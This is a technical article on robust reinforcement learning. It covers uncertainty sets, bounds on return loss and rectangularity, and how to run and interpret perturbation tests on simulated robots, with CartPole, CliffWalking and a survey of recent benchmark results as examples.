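Random replacement at rate ε gives the kernel (1 − ε) P₀(· | s, a) + ε P̄(· | s), where P̄ is the average of the nominal kernel over all actions in that state. This has the form of a kernel in the contamination set, with R = ε and q = P̄. Because P̄ gives probability only to states that some action can reach, q also satisfies Hwang and Hong's restriction. The altered kernel is therefore in the adjacent set of size ε, which is contained in the full R-contamination set and so in the total variation ball.

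A slightly smaller set is enough, because the random draw sometimes selects the action the agent had already chosen. With n actions, R = ε(n − 1)/n is sufficient, which is 0.05 for CartPole at ε = 0.1.

Sticky actions also fit, with R = ς, because they too mix the nominal kernels of different actions. The guarantee still holds even though they depend on the previous action. Grand-Clément proves that an adversary that can choose separately for each state and action cannot lower a memoryless policy's return any further by using the whole history.

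These sets alter only the transition kernel. If the reward depends on the executed action, as with a control cost, the guarantee must also allow for a change in reward. Panaganti and Kalathil do not analyze uncertain rewards but note that one can handle them in a similar way.

### A guarantee is not a forecast

If a perturbed environment belongs to the set, a policy's expected return in the test cannot fall below its worst-case value, but it can be far higher. On the edge route, the worst-case value for the adjacent set is −250, while the average return under random replacement is −44.

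The two criteria can also favour different policies. In CliffWalking with ε = R = 0.004, excluding falls from the start cell, which lower every route's return equally, the edge route averages about −14 under random replacement and the middle row about −15. In the worst case, the edge route drops to about −17 while the middle row stays near −15. A robust policy therefore takes the middle row and scores slightly worse in the random test than a non-robust policy that takes the edge route.

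If only the average score under random replacement at a known ε matters, the right method is to train with random replacement at that ε. The resulting policy is optimal for the test's kernel, so no robust policy can score higher there. A robust policy is useful when errors might come at the worst moments or when their pattern is unknown.

### A shifted constant lies outside them

If CartPole's cart is made 1% heavier, it moves at 0.193 metres per second instead of 0.195 after a first push to the right from rest. CartPole is deterministic, so the nominal and shifted kernels each put probability 1 on a different next state. Their total variation distance is therefore 1, the largest possible.

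The same argument applies to any change of mass, friction or stiffness that alters the next state in a deterministic simulator, even slightly. A total variation ball excludes the altered environment unless its radius is 1, in which case it contains every kernel and lets the adversary choose every next state. The R-contamination set is the same as the ball when the simulator is deterministic. Hwang and Hong's adjacent set excludes the heavier cart even at R = 1, because the nominal cart has only two possible next states, one for each push, and the heavier cart reaches neither.

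Two other popular sets do no better. They limit how much the adversary can change the relative probabilities of outcomes, one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the other the chi-square divergence. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* that both sets admit only next states that the nominal kernel can already produce.

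Some action perturbations fall on the same side of the boundary as parameter perturbations. Additive action noise changes the executed action at every step, so in a deterministic simulator it also has a total variation distance of 1 from the nominal kernel, at any σ above zero. So does a constant offset or a weak motor. At small sizes, these sets can cover faults that occur only occasionally and leave the other steps unchanged.

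The conclusion also depends on the simulator being deterministic. If the nominal CartPole added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the four state variables, the next-state distributions for the nominal cart and the 1% heavier one would overlap heavily, and the distance between them after that first push would be about 0.13. For a cart of twice the mass, the distance would still be almost exactly 1. Dividing the states into coarse cells can also reduce the distance, because a small shift often leaves the next state in the same cell.

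Hwang and Hong's action test uses random replacement, so a robust policy can have a guarantee for that test but not for their parameter test on the same simulator. This is awkward because both they and Panaganti and Kalathil name a robot's mass and friction among the mismatches that motivate their work. A robust policy may still do well when the mass changes, but the theorem does not apply there, so only experiments can establish it.

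### Measuring how far the next state moves

Total variation depends on whether two next states differ, but not on how much. The *Wasserstein distance* also depends on the size of the difference. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes its form as "mass × distance". In a deterministic simulator, each kernel puts all its probability on one next state, so the Wasserstein distance between two kernels is the distance between their next states.

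The table compares both measures for CartPole's first push from rest. The Wasserstein column uses the straight-line distance across the four state variables, and only the two velocities change.

| Change | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Cart 1% heavier | 1 | 0.003 |
| Cart twice as heavy | 1 | 0.17 |
| Random replacement, ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Random replacement, ε = 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

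In total variation, adding 1% to the cart's mass is a bigger change than taking away all of the agent's control. The Wasserstein column puts the four changes in a far more sensible order. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) recommends sets based on this kind of distance because they remain meaningful when two distributions have no outcome in common, so they work for deterministic simulators.

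Wasserstein balls have drawbacks of their own. The distance between states adds metres per second to radians per second, so rescaling one variable changes which environments are close. The ball also contains strange environments that no change of mass could produce. With a radius of 0.05, for example, the adversary could move the cart from the centre of the track past its end, a distance of about 2.4, in 2% of steps, which would end the episode.

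A tester also cannot assume that the same radius will work for different kinds of uncertainty set. Huang and colleagues warn that equal radii may not describe comparable perturbations, and *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) calls the problems for different sets "fundamentally different", so results for one may not help with another.

### How much return a mismatch can cost

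A related calculation bounds the loss in a given policy's return without finding the worst kernel. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ). Suppose also that in every state, the policy's next-state distributions in the nominal and test environments differ by at most ε in total variation.

Let D be the largest difference between the policy's values in the two environments. After one step, the expected value of the next state can differ for two reasons. The distribution has changed, which accounts for at most ε/(1 − γ), and the values themselves differ, which accounts for at most D. Both count with a factor γ, so

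D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, which gives D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

Researchers call this bound the *simulation lemma*. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it gives 99 out of a maximum return of 100, so it is almost uninformative. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the bound is so loose because it adds another ε to the probability on which the two environments differ at every step, without accounting for the probability that already differs, so the total soon exceeds 100%.

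A better bound comes from running the two environments side by side. According to a standard result that *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses, one can draw the two next states together so that they differ with a probability equal to the total variation distance. As long as both copies are in the same state, they therefore separate at the next step with probability at most ε. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)^t. Only separated copies can earn different rewards, and the difference is at most 1 per step, so

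D ≤ Σ γ^t [ 1 − (1 − ε)^t ] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With the same numbers this gives about 50. The next table compares the bounds at γ = 0.99.

| ε | Simulation lemma | Side-by-side bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 91 |
| 1 | 9,900 | 99 |

Lobel and Parr derive the second bound slightly differently and prove that it cannot be improved under these assumptions. Their example has two states. In the nominal environment, the agent stays in the first state forever and receives a reward of 1 per step. In the perturbed version, it moves with probability ε at each step to the second state, where it receives no reward and can never leave.

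CartPole would match this example if a single wrong push always ended the episode. Random replacement at ε = 0.02 changes 1% of the pushes, so the bound allows a loss of half the discounted return. A well-balanced pole survives an occasional wrong push, so the real loss is normally much smaller. For a heavier cart, the distance is 1 and the bound is 99, so it guarantees only the first reward.

The bounds compare one policy in two environments. Lobel and Parr show that twice the bound also limits how far the best policy for the simulator can fall short of the best policy for the test environment.

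Wasserstein distance gives a more useful bound for small changes in the physics, but it requires an extra assumption. Suppose the policy's nominal value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and the next-state distributions differ by at most ρ. Then each step lowers the expected value by at most γLρ, and the total loss is at most γLρ/(1 − γ). If L were 10 and the 1% heavier cart moved the next state by no more than 0.0034 anywhere, the loss would be at most about 3.4 out of 100. The assumption about L is the weak point, because near the angle at which CartPole ends the episode, a tiny difference in state can change the value from high to zero. A policy that depends on precise timing has many such states.

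### One mass, many states

Letting the adversary choose separately for every state and action makes the robust Bellman equation work. Researchers call such a set *rectangular*, because, like a rectangle, it contains every combination of the separate choices. (A weaker version lets the adversary choose once per state, for all actions together.)

A wrong mass, by contrast, is a single number that affects the next state after every action in every state. If the cart is heavy when pushed to the right, it is equally heavy when pushed to the left. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) states the general rule that when the same unknown parameter affects two different state-action pairs, the resulting set is in general not rectangular.

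To use the Bellman equation anyway, one has to enlarge the set until it is rectangular. The enlarged set includes a cart that is heavy whenever the pole needs a quick correction and light whenever a push would overshoot. Protecting a policy against this cart lowers its return, even though the cart cannot exist. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) criticizes rectangular sets in general for this reason, particularly where the transition probabilities depend on a few common factors.

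Even random replacement has this problem in a mild form. The test uses the same ε everywhere, but a rectangular set that contains this perturbation also allows an adversary to make errors only in the cells beside the cliff.

A two-state example from Grand-Clément shows how large the effect can be. The agent starts in state A, has no choice of action, and earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. From either state, it moves to A with probability λ and to B otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the maximum return is 10. If λ is unknown but the same in both states, the worst λ is about 0.47, which still gives a return of about 5. If the adversary can set λ separately in each state, it picks 0 in A and 1 in B, so the state changes at every step and the return is 0.

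Rectangularity is hard to give up, though. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards only if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately in each state, possibly after mixtures of the kernels are added to the set. For general sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases.

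### Fixed and changing kernels

Hwang and Hong's definition allows the kernel to change at every step, while an error in mass usually stays constant for a whole episode. They raise this objection themselves and reply that Iyengar proved the two versions equivalent if the agent's policy is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state, and the task has an infinite horizon with discounted rewards. A policy that is optimal against changing kernels is then also optimal against a fixed one.

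The reply is correct for the sets they use, but it answers only part of the objection. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's definition of a "static" adversary, which must choose the same distribution each time the agent returns to the same state and action but can choose freely for every other pair. The kernel is therefore fixed in time, but it can still make the cart heavy in one state and light in the next.

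Without rectangularity, the equivalence fails. If λ in the two-state example must be the same in both states but can change over time, the adversary alternates it between 0 and 1, and the return is again 0, compared with about 5 for a fixed λ.

The condition on the policy matters too. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which. A stationary policy can do no better in the worst case than choose at random each time, which guarantees a return of about 2.4 at γ = 0.9. An agent with memory can choose at random once, learn from the result which action is rewarded, and choose correctly from then on, for a return of about 4.3. The unknown here affects both actions at once, like the strength of CartPole's push. Grand-Clément proves that memory cannot raise the guarantee when the set is rectangular,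 meaning that the adversary can choose separately for each state and action. With such a set, an agent that can work out how heavy its cart is therefore has no advantage in the worst case.

### Recent work on less cautious sets

Much of the theory from 2025 and 2026 still relies on rectangular sets. Huang and colleagues prove guarantees for learning with rectangular Wasserstein sets when states and actions are continuous, as they are for most robots. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed to learn with rectangular sets on continuous states. A rectangular Wasserstein set can treat a small error in mass as small, but the adversary can still vary the error from state to state.

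Other researchers look for sets that link the states but remain manageable. In one kind, every next-state distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions that all states share. Grand-Clément shows that this case is as easy as a rectangular one if the reward does not depend on the next state. Otherwise, even a single shared distribution makes the worst-case return NP-hard to calculate. A wrong mass fits this pattern poorly because it moves each next state by a different amount. In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study sets that limit the adversary's total deviation over all states, so more deviation in one state leaves less for the others. They give the first algorithms for calculating a policy's worst-case return over such sets.

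Using uncertainty sets that are not rectangular can reduce caution at the expense of weaker guarantees. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows such sets, but its bound on the learner's error gets worse the further the set is from the nearest rectangular one.

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) comes closest to a parameter test. A single list of parameters determines the whole kernel, as in a simulator, and the adversary can change those parameters only by a limited amount at each step. Setting that limit to zero gives the special case of a mass that is wrong but constant.

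## Running a perturbation test and reading its result

Robustness theory seldom gives useful guarantees about changes such as a heavier torso or a weaker motor, so testers have to measure their effects. Two careful testers can compare the same policies in the same simulator and still disagree about which is most robust, because the result depends heavily on the details of the measurement.

### Training and freezing the policies

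Most tests compare training methods, and a single trained policy is weak evidence about a method because training uses random numbers for the network's initial weights, exploration and starting states. A *seed* is the number that starts the random generator, so two runs with the same seed draw the same numbers. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents software for training robots in the Gazebo simulator, reports two groups of five runs on a hovering task. The five learning curves coincided when the runs shared a seed and spread widely when each run had a different one, though nothing else had changed.

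The tester therefore trains several policies per method, each from its own seed. If the return varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, detecting a true difference of Δ between two methods takes about this many runs of each:

n ≈ 16 (σ/Δ)²

This is the usual formula for a test that finds a real difference 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies it to training runs of language models, where σ is about 5 percentage points. Confirming a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Five runs per method, a common number in robustness studies, can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8σ or more.

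Results from a few runs can also look more precise than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives results for up to 20 seeds per task. On two tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

Many programs rescale each observation using a running average, so freezing a policy means stopping updates to that average as well as the training algorithm. Otherwise, the policy keeps adapting during the test. The evaluations in *GzDRL* freeze the average too.

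The tester should also decide in advance which saved version of the agent to freeze, because performance can swing late in training and picking each agent's best version would overstate the performance of an unstable method. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports how much the return varied across the last 20 of 501 saved versions. The standard deviation was typically 5 to 21 points for agents trained with DQN, depending on the variant and the task, and at most 0.6 for the paper's own method.

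### Running paired episodes

Each frozen policy runs many episodes at each perturbation level, but extra episodes cannot make up for a shortage of policies. Let σ_T be the standard deviation between training runs and σ_E the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. With n policies and m episodes each, the average return has a standard error of

√( σ_T²/n + σ_E²/(nm) )

Suppose σ_T is 300 and σ_E is 400. Five policies with 20 episodes each give a standard error of 140. Running 200 episodes per policy lowers it only to 135. Keeping the original total of 100 episodes but dividing them equally among ten policies lowers it to 103.

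*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates a third source of variation, the maps on which an agent is tested. Randomly drawn physical constants add the same kind of variation to a perturbation test. If the tester draws only three sets of constants, running more episodes on those three will not show how the agent performs under a fourth.

To compare two policies, the tester gives both the same list of episode seeds, so that episode 7 starts in the same state and has the same noise for each. The tester then averages the differences within pairs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, derives how much this helps. Over n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

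(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of results and ρ is the correlation between them. Unpaired runs lack the last term. With equal spreads and ρ = 0.9, pairing cuts the variance to a tenth, which is worth as much as ten times the runs. In Sharma's simulated economy, where a seed fixed the training as well as the evaluation, most correlations were above 0.9, and pairing turned an inconclusive effect on wealth inequality into a clear one. With ρ near zero, pairing gains nothing, and with a negative ρ it makes the estimate worse. Pairing only the test episodes also leaves the variation between training runs untouched.

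Paired draws can become misaligned. If one policy knocks something over and the simulator draws a random number for the collision, every later draw in that episode shifts by one place. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) mentions a remedy: tying each draw to a particular event instead of its place in the sequence. Chen and colleagues give each perturbation its own seeded random stream, which at least keeps the perturbations from affecting one another's draws.

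### How Robust Gymnasium sets up a test

Gu and colleagues' software lets a researcher build a test by choosing one of more than sixty tasks, a disruptor for the observations, actions or environment, and a schedule for when the disruptor acts. The disruptor can add random noise or act as an adversary. An environment disruptor can also change the robot's body or surroundings, for example by lengthening the torso from 0.3 to 0.5 or moving a table. In one adversarial version, a language model receives the current state and reward and returns a false state for the agent to act on.

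In their HalfCheetah experiments, Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. The return of PPO agents fell as the noise grew, and fell faster for agents trained without noise. On Ant, a four-legged robot, disturbances every 50 steps did more harm than disturbances every 100 steps. They used only three seeds for single-agent tasks, so small differences between their curves mean little.

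The label on a result needs checking against the set-up. Gu and colleagues define a "post-training" test as one with disturbances only after training, but they also use the label for an experiment with noise in the rewards during training and none in the test. A frozen policy doesn't use its reward, so reward noise during the test could change only the recorded score.

Using the same seed does not fully pair episodes in the example code for Robust Gymnasium. The code disturbs every k-th step, but its step counter keeps running when a new episode begins. With k = 100, the first disturbance of the second episode comes at step 40 for a policy that fell after 60 steps in the first episode, and at step 100 for a policy that lasted 1,000 steps. The noise comes from Python's general random generator, which the seed of a Gymnasium environment does not control. To pair the episodes, the tester has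 to reset both the counter and that generator.

### Choosing levels and combinations

The levels should include zero, the sizes of mismatch the tester expects, and some larger ones that show where the policy fails. Wide gaps between levels are risky because performance can collapse over a short range. Panaganti and Kalathil use a betting game in which a player stakes money on coin flips until the balance reaches $100 or zero. Their nominal coin lands heads, and wins the bet, with probability 0.6. A patient player with $50 does best by betting $1 at a time, which wins almost every game. The same strategy still wins more than 99.9% of games at 0.55, but only half at 0.5 and about one in 23,000 at 0.45. Testing only at 0.6 and 0.55 would miss the drop between 0.55 and 0.45.

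The plot should have a thin line for each trained policy as well as the average. An average return of 500 could come from ten mediocre policies, or from five that walk well and five that fall immediately.

Testing one constant at a time misses interactions. In CartPole with a quarter of the normal push, a pole at rest can recover from a lean of up to about 13 degrees. With a cart four times as heavy, the maximum is about 14. Both angles are beyond the 12-degree limit at which the episode ends, so a policy might pass either test. With both changes together, the maximum falls to 3.6 degrees, and many poles well within the 12-degree limit cannot recover. Testing even a few dozen random combinations can expose such a failure.

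### Four ways to summarize a curve

Suppose a tester increases the torso mass of a simulated robot and measures these average returns for two policies. The numbers are invented.

| Extra torso mass | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1,000 | 520 | 460 | 420 | 400 |
| Policy B | 640 | 620 | 600 | 520 | 380 |

The curves cross twice. A is better at the nominal mass, B is better from 20% to 60%, and A is slightly better again at 80%. The common summaries disagree about which policy is better:

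| Summary | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | 1,000 | 640 | A |
| Mean over the altered levels | 450 | 530 | B |
| Return at the worst level | 400 | 380 | A |
| Drop from nominal to worst level | 60% | 41% | B |

The *nominal return* ignores robustness altogether, but it is the right measure if the real robot matches the simulator.

The *mean over levels* depends on which levels the tester includes. If the nominal level is included, A has the higher mean, 560 to 552. A plain mean also weights every level equally, which makes sense only if the robot is about equally likely to encounter each one.

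The *worst-level* score depends on where the test stops. Without the 80% level, B has the better worst-level score, 520 to 420. This score is also much weaker than the worst-case value in robust decision theory, which covers every environment in a set. The lowest score among the four tested masses may not even be the lowest between 0% and 80%.

The *relative drop* favours B because B started from a lower return, even though A has the higher return at the level where the tester measures the drop. Even a robot that stands still can look perfectly robust by this measure. The example code for Robust Gymnasium gives the robot a "healthy reward" in addition to its reward for moving forward, so a policy that never takes a step might collect 300 points at every mass, for a drop of 0%.

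Percentage drops also depend on the zero point of the reward scale. If the task gave every policy an extra 1,000 points per episode, A's drop would shrink from 60% to 30% even though it behaved the same way. In CliffWalking, where returns are negative, a percentage drop makes no sense. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each return against two fixed reference values for the task.

A tester who picks the summary after seeing the curves can make either policy look better. It is better to choose the summary beforehand, based on how the robot will be used, and to publish the whole curve too.

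### Separating a fragile policy from a harder task

None of the four summaries separates a policy's fragility from the added difficulty of controlling a heavier robot. To do that, the tester can subtract each policy's return from the best return that newly trained agents reach at the same mass, which gives the policy's shortfall:

| Extra torso mass | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
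| Best return found | 1,000 | 900 | 760 | 600 | 420 |
| Shortfall of policy A | 0 | 380 | 300 | 180 | 20 |
| Shortfall of policy B | 360 | 280 | 160 | 80 | 40 |

Policy A's return is lowest at 80% extra mass, but hardly any policy could do better there. Its main weakness is at 20%, where it loses 480 points, only 100 of which are due to the heavier body. An engineer who looked only at the returns would try to improve A at 80% instead. Policy B falls furthest short on the nominal robot, so its main problem is poor general performance.

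In the betting game, we can calculate the best achievable result without training an agent. When heads has a probability of only 0.4, a player with $50 does best by betting everything at once, which wins 40% of games. The $1 strategy wins about one game in 640 million, so its success rate has fallen from nearly 100% to nearly zero. The worse coin accounts for 60 of those percentage points and the strategy for the other 40.

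### Test levels inside the training range

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) reports early experiments that show how much a score depends on the distance between training and test values. The robust agent acts in one nominal simulator, but each update to its value estimates uses the worst outcome from three simulators with different constants. With five training runs per method, the robust agent beat the ordinary agent in all nine tasks when tested on values it had not trained on. It also beat an agent trained with domain randomization over the same three values in the two tasks that included this comparison.

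Some of the values in these tests were close to the agent's training values. In a pendulum task, the agent trained at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and was tested at 1.5 to 1.7, well outside the training range. In a cart-pole task, however, it trained with poles of 0.5, 1.9 and 2.1 metres, and one of the test poles was 2.0 metres long. A "larger test set" for the cart-pole ran from 0.5 to 1.9 metres, entirely inside the training range, and included two of the training lengths.

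Mankowitz and colleagues then changed the training values. Scores rose when they raised the third pendulum value towards the test values. In the cart-pole task, scores fell when they lengthened the longest training pole to 3.5 metres, far beyond the test poles. The ordinary agent had trained only at the smallest value of each range, which was the furthest from the test values in these two tasks. When they trained it on a longer pole instead, it did about as well as the robust agent in the cart-pole task. Much of the robust agent's lead in that task therefore seems to have come from how far the ordinary agent's training value was from the test values.

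A report should give the training range next to each test level. Chen and colleagues do this for a simulated humanoid tested under 29 altered conditions, of which six are inside the training range, 18 are on its edge and five are beyond it.

### Tuning on the test

Robust training methods have a setting for how much mismatch to guard against, such as the radius of the uncertainty set. If the tester picks the setting that scores best in the test, that score is not a fair estimate of performance under new perturbations.

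Panaganti and Kalathil illustrate this with FrozenLake on an eight-by-eight grid. In their nominal version, the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.4. In the test version, this falls to 0.2, and the environment also replaces the agent's action at random with some probability. Their main comparison used a total variation radius of 0.7, and the robust policy consistently outperformed the ordinary one. To demonstrate how the radius could be tuned, they computed a policy for each radius from 0.1 to 1.6 and ran 1,000 test games at random-action rates from 0.1 to 0.5. The policy for radius 1.2 won most often at every rate. They did not then test that policy on fresh perturbations, so the result does not show how well it would do under other perturbations.

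The chosen radius is also a poor estimate of the mismatch. If the agent slips to either side with equal probability, as in the standard game, all these test environments are within a total variation distance of 0.2 of the nominal one, so a radius of 0.2 would cover them. As Panaganti and Kalathil define it, the distance cannot exceed 1, so the seven radii from 1.0 to 1.6 describe the same set, and 1.2 should have no advantage over 1.1. Perhaps their program omitted the factor of one half in the definition, in which case 1.2 corresponds to a radius of 0.6.

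Random seeds can cause the same problem. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports that the best settings found by one tuning method on Acrobot, a task with a two-part pendulum, did more than four times worse on new seeds. The paper recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on others. A perturbation test also needs separate perturbations for tuning and testing. For example, a tester could choose the radius using random actions at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, then report results for sticky actions and a heavier robot.

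## What perturbation tests have found

Agents trained to be robust usually score modestly higher than standard agents in perturbed simulators, but both groups do worse as the perturbations grow. Chen and colleagues found this in October 2026 using their library, RobustRLlib. They compared 20 algorithms, 14 robust and six standard, in 220 perturbed environments. Half of the environments were for online agents, which learn by acting in the simulator, and half were for offline agents. The tasks cover walking robots, robot arms and hands, mazes and vehicles. The researchers trained each algorithm five times and ran each resulting policy for 20 episodes per environment.

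### How large the lead is

Chen and colleagues scaled all returns so that 0 usually corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert or another strong reference. They sorted each task's perturbations into four levels of strength. The robust methods outscored the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the strongest. A 10.3-point lead corresponds to a difference in return of about 335 on Hopper and about 1,280 on HalfCheetah.

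The robust methods' lead is largest at the mildest level of mismatch, which suggests that they partly just produce better policies, which would also score higher in the nominal environment. If robust training worked mainly by resisting mismatches, the lead should grow with the mismatch, at least at first. But the lead could also narrow because all the scores are low when a change is so severe that every robot soon falls, and the gaps between them shrink.

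Part of the robust methods' lead also comes from the algorithms they are built on. Most are modified versions of a standard algorithm, and some standard algorithms are stronger than others. The table compares each family of robust methods with all six standard methods together, and then with its own base algorithms. The last column leaves out methods that have no matching base in the comparison.

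| Family of robust methods | Lead over all standard methods | Gain over own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, modified learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, modified simulator | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, modified learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, modified data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, learned model of the dynamics | 9.8 | 2.5 |

The difference is clearest in the last row, where all three methods build on IQL, a standard offline algorithm that does well by itself. They lead the standard group by 9.8 points but improve on IQL by only 2.5, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9. The online gains are better supported, since both of their intervals lie well above zero.

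Even the online gains may be partly due to longer training. Two of the three methods in the first row, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it too. That makes the results comparable with the older ones, but a PPO agent trained for 5 million steps would have been a fairer baseline.

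### What the 220 environments contain

Only eight of the 220 environments disturb the agent's actions, and all eight are mazes in which an adversary opposes or turns the agent's command. The other 212 change gravity, body shape, friction, wind or motor strength, so the main result is almost entirely about parameter perturbations. Of these 212, 76 change motor or engine strength, which can often also be described as a change to the action.

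The four levels differ in size from task to task. For the walking robots, the mildest level changes a constant by 10% and the strongest by 40%, so Hopper's motors lose at most 40% of their strength. The motors of a simulated arm that reaches for a target lose 60% even at the mildest level. The levels are therefore more useful for tracking how scores fall within a task than for comparing tasks.

In the walking tasks, the version of domain randomization built on SAC, another standard algorithm, varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training. The tests change the same three quantities, and the mildest test values are exactly at the edge of the training range. The values further out, up to 40% from nominal, are a harder and more informative test of this method.

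### Which methods resist which perturbations

In further tests on Hopper alone, Chen and colleagues separated the perturbations by where they enter. They perturbed the actions with small random errors, a constant offset and two adversaries that push against the chosen command. To perturb the physics, they weakened the motors to 0.8 times their strength (at once or gradually), made that strength rise and fall during the episode, pushed the torso with 60 newtons, or added noise to the motion. Other tests added noise to the observations, delayed the observations or delayed the actions.

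Domain randomization with SAC, which varies the physics during training, did best when the physics changed and when actions were delayed. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that alters the agent's observations, did best when observations or actions were altered. Training against one kind of fault can therefore help against another.

However, ATLA-SA won the action tests without being compared with any method designed to resist disturbed actions, because the library includes none. It lacks the action adversaries of Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, for instance. The tests also omitted random replacement, and an agent that tolerates a torque error of 0.1 may still fall when a random command replaces its own.

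Memory may explain part of ATLA-SA's success. Its policy uses the last 100 steps, which could help it against the constant offset. Ordinary PPO has no such memory in this test, so comparing ATLA-SA with a PPO agent that has the same memory would show how much the adversary contributes.

The base algorithm also affects these rankings. SAC and similar methods, which reuse old experience, generally scored higher on the walking robots, while methods such as PPO did better in one of the mazes and in car racing. Some of domain randomization's success on Hopper may therefore be due to SAC.

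Offline methods gained less from robust training than online ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a fixed dataset may contain few situations like those in the test, and because offline algorithms already avoid actions that the dataset does not support, which makes them less able to learn unusual corrections.

### Several faults at once

Because real machines rarely have only one fault, Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, under several perturbations at once. Both fell below half of their nominal scores, a larger drop than any single perturbation caused.

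On Hopper, the ranges came from an existing humanoid project. Friction varied between 0.38 and 1.06 times its nominal value, limb masses between 0.81 and 1.17, and motor strength between 0.84 and 1.14. The test also included occasional pushes, noisy torques and a delay of one or two steps. Changes in the physics reduced the score most, but the delay alone, only 8 to 16 milliseconds, reduced it by about two thirds. A hopping robot needs well-timed corrections, and a late one can push it the wrong way.

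In the second task, a robot arm pushed an object to a target. Changed physics again did the most damage. Moving the target by 25 centimetres did the second most, lowering the score by about a quarter. The physics varied widely, with the masses of the arm's segments ranging from 0.03 to 32 times the nominal value and joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times. The sensor noise, by comparison, was one eighth of each reading's normal spread.

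With ranges like these, the ranking depends as much on the chosen sizes as on the kinds of fault. A thousandfold change in damping will usually do more harm than slightly noisy sensors. The Hopper test is better evidence that physics matters most, because its changes are moderate, but it covers only one task and two trained methods. A designer with a different robot would have to repeat the comparison using ranges that suit it.

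### A humanoid and a drawer

An agent can earn a high return and still have a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues used five methods to train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot and measured the return in five conditions beyond the usual training ranges: a very slippery floor, limbs 50% heavier, a centre of mass shifted by 15 centimetres, strong torque noise and an action delay of 80 milliseconds. They separately counted how often the robot stayed upright for 20 seconds with action delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds.

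The two policies with the highest average returns stayed upright in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed commands. The average covered five conditions, only one of which involved a delay, so a policy could do badly there and make up for it in the other four.

SPiDR, a method for safe reinforcement learning, kept both measures high. It trains the agent in many versions of the simulator and adds a penalty where those versions predict different next states, so the agent learns to avoid situations where its safety depends on the exact value of a constant.

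In a second task, a simulated arm had to open a drawer. Both SPiDR and ordinary domain randomization succeeded in 99.6% of episodes under changed friction, mass, damping and delays. The task also set a cap on how much the arm could strain against its joint limits. SPiDR stayed under the cap in 84% of episodes and domain randomization in none. On a real arm, the policy trained with domain randomization might open the drawer reliably but wear out the joints. Each method had only three training runs per task, but these differences are too large for that to matter much.

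### A robot that follows images and instructions

Perturbation tests now also cover *vision-language-action* models, large neural networks that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Chen and colleagues further trained one such model, π0.5, on demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then tested it in simulation under eight kinds of change.

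The model kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest gravity change measured, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The size of the change in the image was a poor predictor of the drop in performance. Blur altered the images by 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance. Blur may hide the battery's position, which remains visible in a brighter image.

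Logs from the physical robot used for this task show a delay of 83 milliseconds between command and execution and an error of about 0.020 radians in the commands. Both values correspond to the second of the four test levels, so the first level is milder than conditions on the real robot and the last two are harsher. Most of the tests described so far lack such measurements, so their levels could be far too mild or far too severe.

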